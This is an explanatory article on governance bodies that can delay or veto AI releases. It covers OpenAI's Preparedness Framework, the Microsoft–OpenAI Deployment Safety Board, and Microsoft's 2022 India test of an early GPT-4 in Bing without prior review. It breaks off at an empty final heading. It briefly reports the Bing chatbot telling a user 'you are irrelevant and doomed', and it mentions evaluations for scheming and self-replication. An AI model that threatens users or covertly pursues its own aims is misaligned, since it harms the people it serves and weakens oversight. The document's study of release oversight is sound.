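# Outside bodies with authority to delay or block AI model releases

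## What it means to hold power over a release

Companies such as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, mostly decide for themselves when to release a new AI model to the public. In a few cases, somebody besides the company's management has a say. OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft run a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviews some models before release. OpenAI's board of directors has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety decisions. Governments also hold or claim powers over releases. These bodies differ greatly in what they can do about a model they think isn't ready. One committee may be able to stop a launch while another can only comment on it, and it is hard to tell which from their names.

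A release means making a model, or a major new way of using it, available to people outside the developer, even in a limited test with a few chosen customers. Sign-off is a recorded approval that the rules require before a release.

### From a trained model to the public

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. After training, staff run automated tests on every covered model in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or ask for evidence that is slower and more expensive to gather, such as a laboratory study by outside testers. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm,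 which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

For a model at the High threshold, staff write a second report, on safeguards. It covers how the harm could happen, the protection against each route, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. SAG then recommends deployment, asks for more testing, or finds the protection too weak and proposes other conditions.

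Employees usually get the model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During internal deployment, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Some of the danger therefore arises before any release, and a body with authority only over releases has no power over it. Outside testers don't always see a model before internal use, either. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one answer was that all outside tests for cyberattack skills and scheming (covert pursuit of the model's own aims) came before broad internal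 use. Another was that outside safety tests finished only afterwards.

Many launches then go through a limited test. OpenAI lists gradually widening access among its possible safeguards, reasoning that careful monitoring of each wider group can catch abuse. A limited test is therefore both a safety measure and a release, and a team that sees it only as a safety measure may not think to ask for sign-off. The last step is general release, to anyone who signs up or pays.

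A reviewer can step in at any of these points, or earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. That clause applied to no model for more than a year, until OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already slowed down by then. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for deployment, and a hold on the largest planned run. OpenAI presents these as its own decisions. Later in September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this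 kind.

Early review is more practical because by launch week the company has booked the servers and briefed the customers, and blocking the release is far more disruptive than it would have been two months before.

### Five kinds of power

The weakest power is to advise, because management may reject the advice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is an advisory body. OpenAI specifies that management can decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". Written advice still has some value if somebody with more power will read it.

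Delay authority is the power to hold back a release until stated concerns are met. OpenAI (2025) described the SSC as having "authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The strength of this power depends on who decides that the concerns are resolved. If the reviewer decides, the delay can last indefinitely and amounts to a veto, but if management decides, the reviewer can only give advice and impose a wait.

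A body has a veto over a release if it can stop the release and management cannot override that decision. It is still a veto if a full board or a court might reverse the decision, as long as the people who want to launch cannot.

The power to order a withdrawal applies after release, so it is easy to overlook when drafting rules about launches. The *Preparedness Framework* has no clause devoted to it. OpenAI promises that if safeguards turn out not to work as expected, it will check the information and review whether they suffice. The board's general power to "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action" is probably broad enough to cover a model already in use. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model), it cannot recall the copies.

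Finally, a body may have no say over any particular release but still be able to replace the people who decide. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has this kind of power because its trustees elect members of the company's board. Electing directors is too slow a process to stop a launch that is days away. If the power affects releases at all, it does so because managers know who chooses the directors they answer to.

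### How far outside is outside?

A committee of the company's own directors is only slightly independent of management. Directors do not run the business day to day, and the board can usually dismiss the managers who do, but directors owe duties to the company and depend on those managers for most of what they know. A business partner is more independent because it has its own shareholders and holds its rights under a contract that the developer cannot change alone. However, it may also make money from the model under review, so it could want the launch as much as the developer does. A government is more independent still, because the company cannot dismiss it and it can enforce its orders with penalties.

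A fair test of how independent a body is from a developer is who appoints and dismisses its members. OpenAI's management appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so SAG is an inside body.

Being outside a developer does not give a body power over its releases, though. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced security practitioners, which Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described as an advisory group. OpenAI wrote that its members "will advise on the boundary between useful, responsible capability and potential misuse", which gives them no power over a launch. Similarly, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes how Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its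 monitoring. Their presence affects what outsiders can find out much more than it affects who decides on a release. Many developers promise "external oversight", according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but the phrase can cover anything from a consultant to a regulator.

### Five questions to ask of any reviewer

1. What triggers a review?
2. Who decides?
3. What happens if the reviewer says nothing?
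4. Who can override the decision?
5. Who outside the company would learn of a breach?

SAG is a convenient test case because OpenAI has published its rules. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. This covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, some agents for internal use only, and changes to an existing model, such as a significant new feature, that make the earlier reports out of date. In doubtful cases, SAG decides whether the framework applies. This is a serious power, because deciding that the framework does not apply makes all its other rules irrelevant.

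The chief executive, or someone they name, decides whether to launch. If SAG says nothing, management may go ahead. Management can override SAG, and the board can override management.

The fifth question has the least satisfactory answer. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation, and the company promises to investigate it. For major deployments, it also publishes its test results and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. A careful reader of a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, might notice a missing test but would find a missing approval much harder to spot. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, provides for reporting certain safety incidents to the authorities, but a skipped review that harms nobody may not count as an incident. OpenAI also promises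 a plan to correct any failure to follow the European code of practice, but it doesn't promise in that passage to tell anyone outside the company.

### A reviewer who has not answered by launch day

Suppose an invented company, Corvid, plans to release a model on a Monday. Its reviewer received the test results two weeks earlier. The biology scores are reassuringly low, but the testers used a version of the model that refuses dangerous questions, so the scores may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, for this sort of reason. The reviewer therefore asks for a new round of tests. On Monday, the tests are still running, and the reviewer has neither approved the release nor objected to it.

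If the rule requires the reviewer's consent, Corvid cannot launch. If the rule lets the reviewer object by a deadline, Corvid can launch, because the worried emails do not count as an objection and nobody has lodged one. If the reviewer only advises, Corvid can launch even if the reviewer explicitly opposes it.

| Rule | Reviewer approves | Reviewer has not answered | Reviewer objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
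| Consent required | Release | No release | No release |
| Objection allowed | Release | Release | No release |
| Advice only | Release | Release | Release |

A consent rule and an objection rule differ only in what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. Under an objection rule, the release can go ahead once the review period ends, so managers can get their launch without arguing for it by handing over test results late or answering questions slowly. A sensible reviewer will lodge a provisional objection early to prevent this. Under a consent rule, the reviewer can block a product by doing nothing and giving no reasons. Companies understandably dislike that and may ask for a deadline after which silence counts as approval. Adding that deadline turns a consent rule into an objection rule, even if the document still calls it a consent rule.

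### Three ways to release without sign-off

Corvid might release the model while the review is still under way. Proving this takes two dates: the release date and the approval date, if approval ever came. A later approval does not undo the breach, although it suggests that the model was safe enough by the reviewer's standards.

Or Corvid might wrongly declare that no review is needed, by calling the model a minor update of one the reviewer has already passed or by calling the launch an experiment. This case is the hardest to detect from outside, because no review file exists and the reviewer may not know there was anything to review. It is also the hardest to judge, because the release looks the same whether the person who decided misread an unclear rule in good faith or wanted to avoid the wait. Evidence about what that person knew and whom they asked matters more here than the dates.

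Corvid might instead release a model over an objection. This case usually leaves the clearest record of the three, because there is likely to be a written "no" and a decision to ignore it. The release breaks the rules if the outside body had a veto, but not if its role was only advisory, though ignoring the advice may still be unwise. An accusation that a company "ignored its safety board" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which power the board had.

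### Why a company might give up discretion

A developer may want to bind itself because a promise that others can enforce is easier to believe than one it can drop when keeping it becomes difficult. Promises about AI releases predictably become harder to keep when a rival is about to launch. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, having earlier said it would release nothing above "medium risk", had opened the way to releasing even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The framework's text is narrower, allowing OpenAI to adjust its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if OpenAI admits the change publicly, and if its protections stay stronger than the competitor's. Even so, OpenAI wrote both the old limit and the new one, and needed nobody else's agreement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first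 safety policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if adequate protections were not ready in time. That policy is voluntary too. Anthropic (2026) issued a third version in February, and by July Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.4. Each revision may have good reasons, but an outsider deciding whether to rely on the promise has to allow for further changes. To make the promise enforceable, the company has to give the power to enforce it to someone it cannot dismiss, and let that person see the evidence in time to act on it. The trigger has to be precise enough that both sides can tell when it applies. A penalty or court order has to be available if the company goes ahead regardless, and the company must not be able to amend the rule alone. Legislators can meet several of these requirements at once, and GovAI notes that company frameworks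 have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

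## How the Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board was set up

Microsoft and OpenAI created the review process behind their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, two years into a partnership in which Microsoft supplied money and supercomputers and OpenAI built the models. The companies' fullest descriptions of the board seem to be two paragraphs, one from each, published in October 2023. The British government was about to host an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and its Technology Secretary had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Both paragraphs are company statements, not contracts, and the companies wrote them for a government at a time when they had obvious reasons to look careful.

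Microsoft (2023) wrote that it and OpenAI had together defined capability thresholds that trigger a review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". It said the companies had wanted a thorough safety review in place well before any law or outside commitment required one. OpenAI (2023) was more specific about the board's power, writing that the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold".

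OpenAI described the board as approving releases, which would let it stop a launch by withholding approval, while Microsoft mentioned only review, which may be no more than advisory. OpenAI's description is probably closer to how the board was meant to work, because people at OpenAI later acted as though a launch could need the board's approval. They complained that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without it, and they disagreed about approvals for certain GPT-4 features and for GPT-4 Turbo.

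### What the board reviewed

OpenAI wrote that the DSB dealt with deployment decisions, not earlier ones such as whether to train a model of a certain size. OpenAI had therefore already paid to train a model by the time the board considered it.

Staff at the two companies prepared the review documents, which Microsoft called "artefacts". Microsoft said they record how each organisation identified, measured and reduced the risks, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and, "as appropriate", evaluations by third parties. The staff worked from Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, and from OpenAI's experience of launching earlier models. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft later reviewed the finished product by itself, when it could check whether filters and other protections worked.

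OpenAI's account of GPT-4's testing gives some idea of what such a file might contain. Outside testers examined whether the model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, whether connecting it to other tools created dangers, and whether it could replicate itself. In the weapons tests, they put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research with no loss of accuracy. Cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some software flaws but was poor at building working attacks on them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources. OpenAI did not specify which of these results went to the DSB, but the board probably saw most of them, since OpenAI wrote that it strongly emphasized adversarial testing and explicitly considered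 alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

Neither company mentioned any testers working for the board. According to the published description, its members judged a launch from papers written by colleagues of the people who wanted to launch. Review committees often operate this way, and it can work if the members know enough to spot what the papers leave out.

### What triggered a review

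Neither company published the thresholds. Their statements give no test score, list of dangerous skills or amount of computing power, so an outsider cannot work out which models the DSB should have reviewed.

In explaining the name of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave a reason for not tying safety rules to model size: better algorithms can make a model much more capable without making it bigger. That is a fair point, but a capability threshold is awkward to apply. A developer knows how much computing power it is using before training ends, but it has to test a model to learn what the model can do, and Microsoft listed this testing as part of the DSB's review. Somebody therefore has to judge that a model is probably above the threshold before the board reviews it. Under OpenAI's current framework, SAG settles doubtful cases, but neither company has explained who did so for the DSB. If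 it was the product team, the threshold depended on that team's willingness to submit its own work.

"Downstream deployment" is also unclear. The phrase presumably means putting a model into a further product, as Microsoft did when it built Bing Chat, its search chatbot, partly on GPT-4. The companies may have needed one review before a model was first deployed, after which both could use it freely, or a separate review for each important new use. OpenAI's phrase "decisions by either party" fits separate reviews better, because adding GPT-4 to ChatGPT and adding it to Bing were decisions by two different companies. But Microsoft doesn't mention the board in its account of the Bing Chat launch, which covers red-teaming (testing by simulated attack), filters, limits on the length of conversations and a gradual rollout. Microsoft may have thought that its paragraph on the DSB, earlier in the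 same document, already covered this.

The companies also didn't say whether updates to an approved model, such as a faster version or a new ability to read images, needed a new review. Reasonable people could disagree about this, and without written, published rules, the later disputes about GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo are much harder to judge.

The two companies also gave different impressions of how often they had used the board. Microsoft wrote that it had been through the process for "several frontier models, including GPT-4". OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment" and mentioned no lessons from other reviews. These statements can both be true, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and the board could have reviewed more models by October. Microsoft may also have counted different versions of GPT-4 separately, or included trial runs on models below the threshold.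 The companies seem to have drafted their statements separately, since Microsoft referred to OpenAI's forthcoming "Risk-Informed Development Policy" while OpenAI was already calling it the Preparedness Framework. If GPT-4 was the first model to qualify, the board had existed for a year or more before it had an eligible model to review.

### Who decided

Neither of the companies' 2023 statements names any member of the DSB or specifies the number of seats, how the companies divided them, who chaired the meetings or how the members voted. Microsoft's statement does name Brad Smith and Kevin Scott as co-chairs of its internal Responsible AI Council. The partnership contract may well contain the DSB's rules, and so may the record of *Musk v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit by OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk that went to trial in 2026.

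Whether Microsoft could use the DSB to block an OpenAI launch depends on the board's voting rule. On a hypothetical board of six, with three members from each company, a unanimity rule would let any one member stop a launch. Under a simple majority rule, Microsoft's three members could still block an OpenAI launch, but only by voting together, because OpenAI's three would need just one more vote. If the chair also had a casting vote, the chair's company could approve its own launch even if all three of the other company's members objected, so a chair from OpenAI would remove Microsoft's veto. OpenAI's statement that the DSB "approves" deployments is consistent with all of these rules.

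The word "approves" suggests that a release needed the board's consent and could not go ahead if the board did not respond. A deadline or emergency procedure elsewhere in the rules could change that, but neither company mentioned one.

It is also unclear who could override the board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* in May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described OpenAI as "an entirely independent company" governed by its nonprofit, and said that Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and did not control the company (Altman, 2023). Microsoft could still have held a contractual right to block some launches without controlling the company in the usual sense. But a veto over OpenAI's most important launches would have been a notable exception to that independence, and Altman did not mention one. His written testimony described the checks on GPT-4 in some detail, including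 more than six months of testing and the work of outside experts, but it left out the DSB, possibly because he considered it a minor procedural matter, which it may have been.

According to OpenAI's description of the rules, neither company was allowed to release a model alone, because the board had to approve decisions by "either party". In practice, both had the means to do so. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models to anyone except Microsoft. Because Microsoft had the weights on its own servers, it could release a model without OpenAI's help. The DSB could therefore restrain Microsoft only if Microsoft followed the procedure or if a contract penalized Microsoft for ignoring it.

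Microsoft's latest agreement with OpenAI, announced in January 2023, allowed both companies to "independently commercialize" OpenAI's technology, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). If the contract made DSB approval a condition of that right, the board had legal force. If the DSB was a separate understanding between safety teams, a company that skipped it might have broken a promise without breaching the contract. The two companies' published descriptions do not establish which was the case, so it is unclear how serious any bypass was.

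Neither statement promised to tell anyone outside the companies about a breach. The companies did not undertake to publish the board's decisions, report them to a regulator or record an approval in a system card. Accounts differ on whose board it was. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, called it "OpenAI's safety board" in a letter to Altman. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), a report on the testimony of the former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell, also called it the company's own. Both companies, which were in a position to know, describe it as joint. This affects how the India test looks, because a company that bypasses a joint board ignores a procedure it helped to write, not just its partner's rules.

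### Is a business partner a real check?

Microsoft is arguably qualified to review AI models, because it has staff who can read a test report critically. In 2018 it set up a team to attack its own AI systems, and by the end of 2023 more than 400 of its staff worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. Its engineers also helped test GPT-4.

Microsoft also had something to lose, because it was selling OpenAI's models to businesses under its own name. It had promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over the models' output and to pay any damages, provided they used its safeguards. This promise didn't cover harms such as biological weapons, but a company that will be sued when a product goes wrong has a reason to scrutinize it before launch. If the DSB did need both companies' agreement, Microsoft could also block a release.

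The DSB also gave OpenAI a check on Microsoft. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a post on an internet forum, raised the worry that OpenAI's caution would be mostly irrelevant if it had to hand its models to Microsoft, which could then release them less carefully. Two qualifications were later added to the post. The first was that Microsoft probably did not have full, immediate access to everything OpenAI made, because Bing Chat launched on a less refined version of GPT-4 than OpenAI had by then. The second was that the DSB existed. A joint board is a sensible answer to the post's worry, and it may have been more valuable as a way for OpenAI to slow Microsoft down than the reverse. Campbell testified that Microsoft was the company that deployed early in the India case.

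The case against the board is that both companies wanted to release GPT-4 quickly. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building its models into search, office software and its cloud business, so a month's delay would have hurt both companies and helped their competitors. A joint board can be very useful when only one partner is in a hurry, but the second partner's approval adds little when a rival is about to launch and both are rushing. The evidence was not very independent either, since colleagues who spend months on a shared project tend to miss the same problems. Microsoft's red-teamers worked with OpenAI's on the model, and staff from both companies wrote the file.

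A partner's interests can also shift. By 2026 Microsoft was releasing its own models, including a family of image generators. A partner that is also a competitor might delay a launch for commercial reasons but cite safety, so its veto could become stronger but less trustworthy.

The DSB looks like a reasonable safeguard against one company rushing ahead of the other, but a poor one against both rushing together. Microsoft no longer argues that company reviews are enough for the most advanced systems. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing before release, in addition to internal tests and independent assessment.

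### Does the board still exist?

The companies published little about the DSB after October 2023. That month, Microsoft promised that its first annual transparency report would cover how its governance systems worked. The report, published in May 2024, did not mention the DSB, even in a box about working with OpenAI. There, Microsoft credited OpenAI's alignment research, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its own Responsible AI Standard as the foundation for safe deployment. A timeline of Microsoft's responsible AI work also omits the DSB and lists the release of a software dashboard as its entry for 2021.

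OpenAI said in its 2023 statement that the roles of the Deployment Safety Board and the Preparedness Framework might change, and its later descriptions of how it oversees launches focus on its own bodies. In February 2025, OpenAI presented its Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board as its "structured oversight". Two months later, it released a new version of the framework, whose summary of the decision process includes no role for Microsoft.

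Microsoft, meanwhile, built up its own reviews. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that these had covered every flagship model added to Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to developers. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. Microsoft also has a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from the OpenAI document of the same name. In an entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk under its own framework that it cannot sufficiently reduce.

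These reviews could replace only part of what the DSB did. As OpenAI described it in 2023, the DSB covered both Microsoft's products and ChatGPT. The reviews let Microsoft keep an OpenAI model out of its own products but do not give it a say over what OpenAI puts into ChatGPT.

This evidence does not prove that the companies closed the board. A joint committee could have continued under the partnership contract without appearing in either company's own policies, and Microsoft's silence in 2024 came only seven months after it had described the DSB to the British government. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and the later changes to the partnership gave both companies a chance to keep the board, change its powers or drop it, but it is unclear which they chose. Campbell's testimony in May 2026 does not show whether the board still exists, because it concerned events several years earlier.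 The October 2023 statements appear to be the last time either company publicly described the DSB as a working body. A clause in the current partnership agreement or a recent system card recording the board's approval could settle the question.

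## The 2022 test of GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, Microsoft's Bing search engine gave some users in India answers from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The DSB had not reviewed the test. This is the best-documented release without the board's sign-off, mainly because Microsoft admitted it in June 2024, after first denying the story.

### What users saw

Microsoft had been testing a chatbot in India for years under the code name Sydney. It told Semafor in early 2023 that the first tests began in late 2020 and used "earlier models". OpenAI shared its next GPT model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and by November people were complaining about Sydney in public. On 23 November, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India posted an exchange in which the chatbot wrote "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman, 2023). The Decoder reported that the November tests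 also covered Indonesia.

Hardly anyone outside noticed until February 2023, when Microsoft launched the new Bing more widely and it began threatening the new users too. Al-Sibai reports in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus then drew attention to the earlier test. Reporters found the old complaints on Microsoft's own forum.

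GPT-4 probably wrote the hostile November messages, which resemble what Bing produced in February, when it was running on GPT-4. But Microsoft later said that the test "mixed in results" from the early model, so other answers presumably came from older systems, and users couldn't tell which was which. Confirming that GPT-4 wrote the messages would require Microsoft's logs.

Microsoft called the test a "small flight" (a flight is its term for an experiment that only some users see). It did not say how many users were included, so the test could have reached a few hundred people or many thousands. Microsoft also gave no start or end date, so the November date comes from the complaints.

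### Microsoft's denial and reversal

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using it. A Microsoft vice president wrote in a post, which GeekWire quoted, that anyone who had tried the new Bing "in the last five weeks" had already used an early version. By that account, which didn't mention the 2022 test in India, the public first used GPT-4 in February.

The missing approval became public through Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance research at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. He told the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed the Bing test in India contained GPT-4 (Roose, 2024). Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. By his account, the board found out from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more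 widely. He acknowledged that much of this was second-hand.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this, saying the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. The article's first version, which the NZ Herald republished, contains only this denial. In a second statement after publication, Shaw said Microsoft had found "after more research" that Bing did run the small test with an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

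The second statement deserves much more weight than the first, because companies rarely invent admissions that hurt them. It also makes the denial look careless at best. If the board approved the tests later, somebody at Microsoft or OpenAI had dealt with the matter at the time, and there was probably a record of it. Shaw may not have asked the right people. But the denial did some damage while it stood. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* told readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations that they would probably be disappointed, noting that Microsoft had denied Kokotajlo's one specific complaint.

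Shaw also said in his first statement that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the early 2023 release of Bing, though Microsoft had earlier dated the joint board's processes to 2021. Both could be true if an earlier committee followed the same processes under another name. In that case, the body that Microsoft bypassed in India may not yet have been called the DSB. That would matter legally but doesn't change much else, since Shaw conceded that no safety board had reviewed the test in advance.

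### How OpenAI's directors found out

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, who were supposed to oversee Altman, learned of the test by accident. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz give the fullest account in a New Yorker investigation from April 2026. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, an employee pulled the director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the episode "just was kind of completely ignored".

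The passage loosely describes the model as an early version of ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was OpenAI's own product, and Microsoft's admission was about a forerunner of GPT-4. Windows Central, summarising a press report on Altman's dismissal, also wrote that Altman was present but did not share the information.

Neither account establishes when Altman heard about the test. Saying he "neglected" to mention it implies that he knew. He may have known and thought it too minor to raise, or known and preferred not to let the directors find out. If he did not know, OpenAI's own people on the safety board had failed to tell their chief executive that a partner had bypassed them. That would be a different failure, and arguably a worse one for the safety board's credibility.

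OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations in the report that Windows Central summarised. When Kokotajlo went public in 2024, OpenAI's spokeswoman had responded with a general statement that the company was proud of its safety record. Altman also answered in general terms when he testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to California Insider, he said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and added that he felt badly about the misunderstandings.

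Helen Toner, who sat on the board with McCauley, testified that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and that by then she "was used to the board not being very informed", according to live notes from the trial by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about hearing nothing before that launch. ChatGPT came out in the same month as the complaints from India. The silence about the India test therefore fits a habit of telling the board little, which hardly excuses Altman but makes it less likely that he singled out this test to hide.

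### What the trial added

Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI employee, testified about the India test. It is harder to tell which event McCauley testified about, because some coverage conflates the test with a later dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. For instance, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls the India deployment one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman, then turns to McCauley within a couple of sentences.

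According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the jury watched parts of McCauley's video deposition, in which she spoke of Altman's resistance to oversight, of lies and of "repeated crisis events". "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", she said. The report attributes no statement about India to her. The skipped safety review came up during the testimony of the next witness, David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, and it concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released that model without a review and had falsely told others that none was needed.

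The India test and the GPT-4 Turbo dispute are separate episodes. Microsoft gave users in India an early version of GPT-4 in 2022, and it has admitted that the review came late. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute arose inside OpenAI about a year later and is about what Altman told his colleagues, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The story of the employee who stopped McCauley is about the India test, and it comes from the New Yorker, not from The Mendocino Voice's report of her testimony.

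| Account | Kind of evidence | Was GPT-4 in the test? | Had a safety board approved it beforehand? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo, June 2024 | Press interview, partly second-hand | Some colleagues believed so | No |
| Microsoft's first statement, June 2024 | Company statement | No | Not addressed, since it denied using the model |
| Microsoft's second statement, June 2024 | Company statement | Yes, an early version | No, but it approved later |
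| Farrow and Marantz, April 2026 | Press investigation | "An early version of ChatGPT" | No |
| Campbell, May 2026 | Sworn testimony | Yes | No |

Microsoft's second press statement is probably the best evidence, even though sworn testimony usually carries more weight. Microsoft ran the test and had good reason to keep denying it.

Madhyamam's later account, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, places Microsoft's confirmation after the New Yorker article, nearly two years too late. It also says OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. The other accounts don't support this claim, which would be important if true. It may be a garbled version of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal story, carried in Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023). That story reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft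 to take its time putting GPT-4 into Bing, which was a warning about the product in general rather than the test in India.

### Do the excuses hold up?

The claim that the model posed little risk is largely true in hindsight. The outside testers' results on self-copying were reassuring, and the complaints from India were about abusive replies from a chatbot. But by Altman's account, OpenAI spent over six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, so in November Microsoft was relying on the model being low-risk while that testing was still under way.

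Even a slapdash review might have raised the question of who would read users' complaints. The better argument against this is that a review would not have caught much, and Toner's testimony that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time suggests that the early ones were weak. Three months later, the wider launch showed the same behaviour, and Microsoft had to limit conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

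Schizer told the jury that a board cannot accept a skipped review even if the model turns out to be safe. He was discussing GPT-4 Turbo, based on facts he had been asked to assume, but the same reasoning applies to the India test. Excusing a skipped review because the model proved safe would set a precedent for staff to skip any review they feel confident about, and they tend to feel confident about their own products.

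The test's limited size probably did not exempt it from DSB review. The DSB's unpublished rules may have exempted small experiments, but Microsoft has not claimed such an exemption, and one would have made the later approval unnecessary. Reviews were also supposed to come before a model's first release, and this seems to have been the first time GPT-4 reached the public in any form.

The people in the test also didn't know they were trying an unreleased model, so they could not decline or be on their guard. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024), published the day after Roose's article, repeated the center's advice that Microsoft and OpenAI test new products in the lab before releasing them to the public. That may be too much to ask, since some faults only show up with real users. The companies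 had already agreed to a review beforehand, which was a much smaller demand.

On the evidence so far, Microsoft, not OpenAI, was responsible for the launch itself. Bing was Microsoft's product, and there is no reliable account of OpenAI approving the test in advance. But that doesn't clear OpenAI of responsibility for what came afterwards. If Kokotajlo is right, the companies' joint safety board learned of the breach and let the wider rollout continue. OpenAI was also responsible for informing its own directors, so Microsoft can't be blamed for Altman's briefings to them.

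### What followed

Microsoft has not said who ordered the test, and no penalty for anyone at the company is publicly known. The safety board gave its approval afterward, and Microsoft released Bing with GPT-4 in February 2023.

Altman lost his job in November 2023, but the India test was at most part of the reason. Toner testified that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, not on any one action. Altman soon returned, and McCauley resigned. In 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

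Kokotajlo took the clearest risk. On leaving, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he believed this could cost him equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would release former employees from such promises. His lawyer, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, pointed out that whistleblower protections typically cover only reports of illegal activity. Skipping a review that two companies had agreed between themselves was probably not illegal, so an employee who reported it could not count on protection.

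## What OpenAI's leaders were told about approvals for GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo

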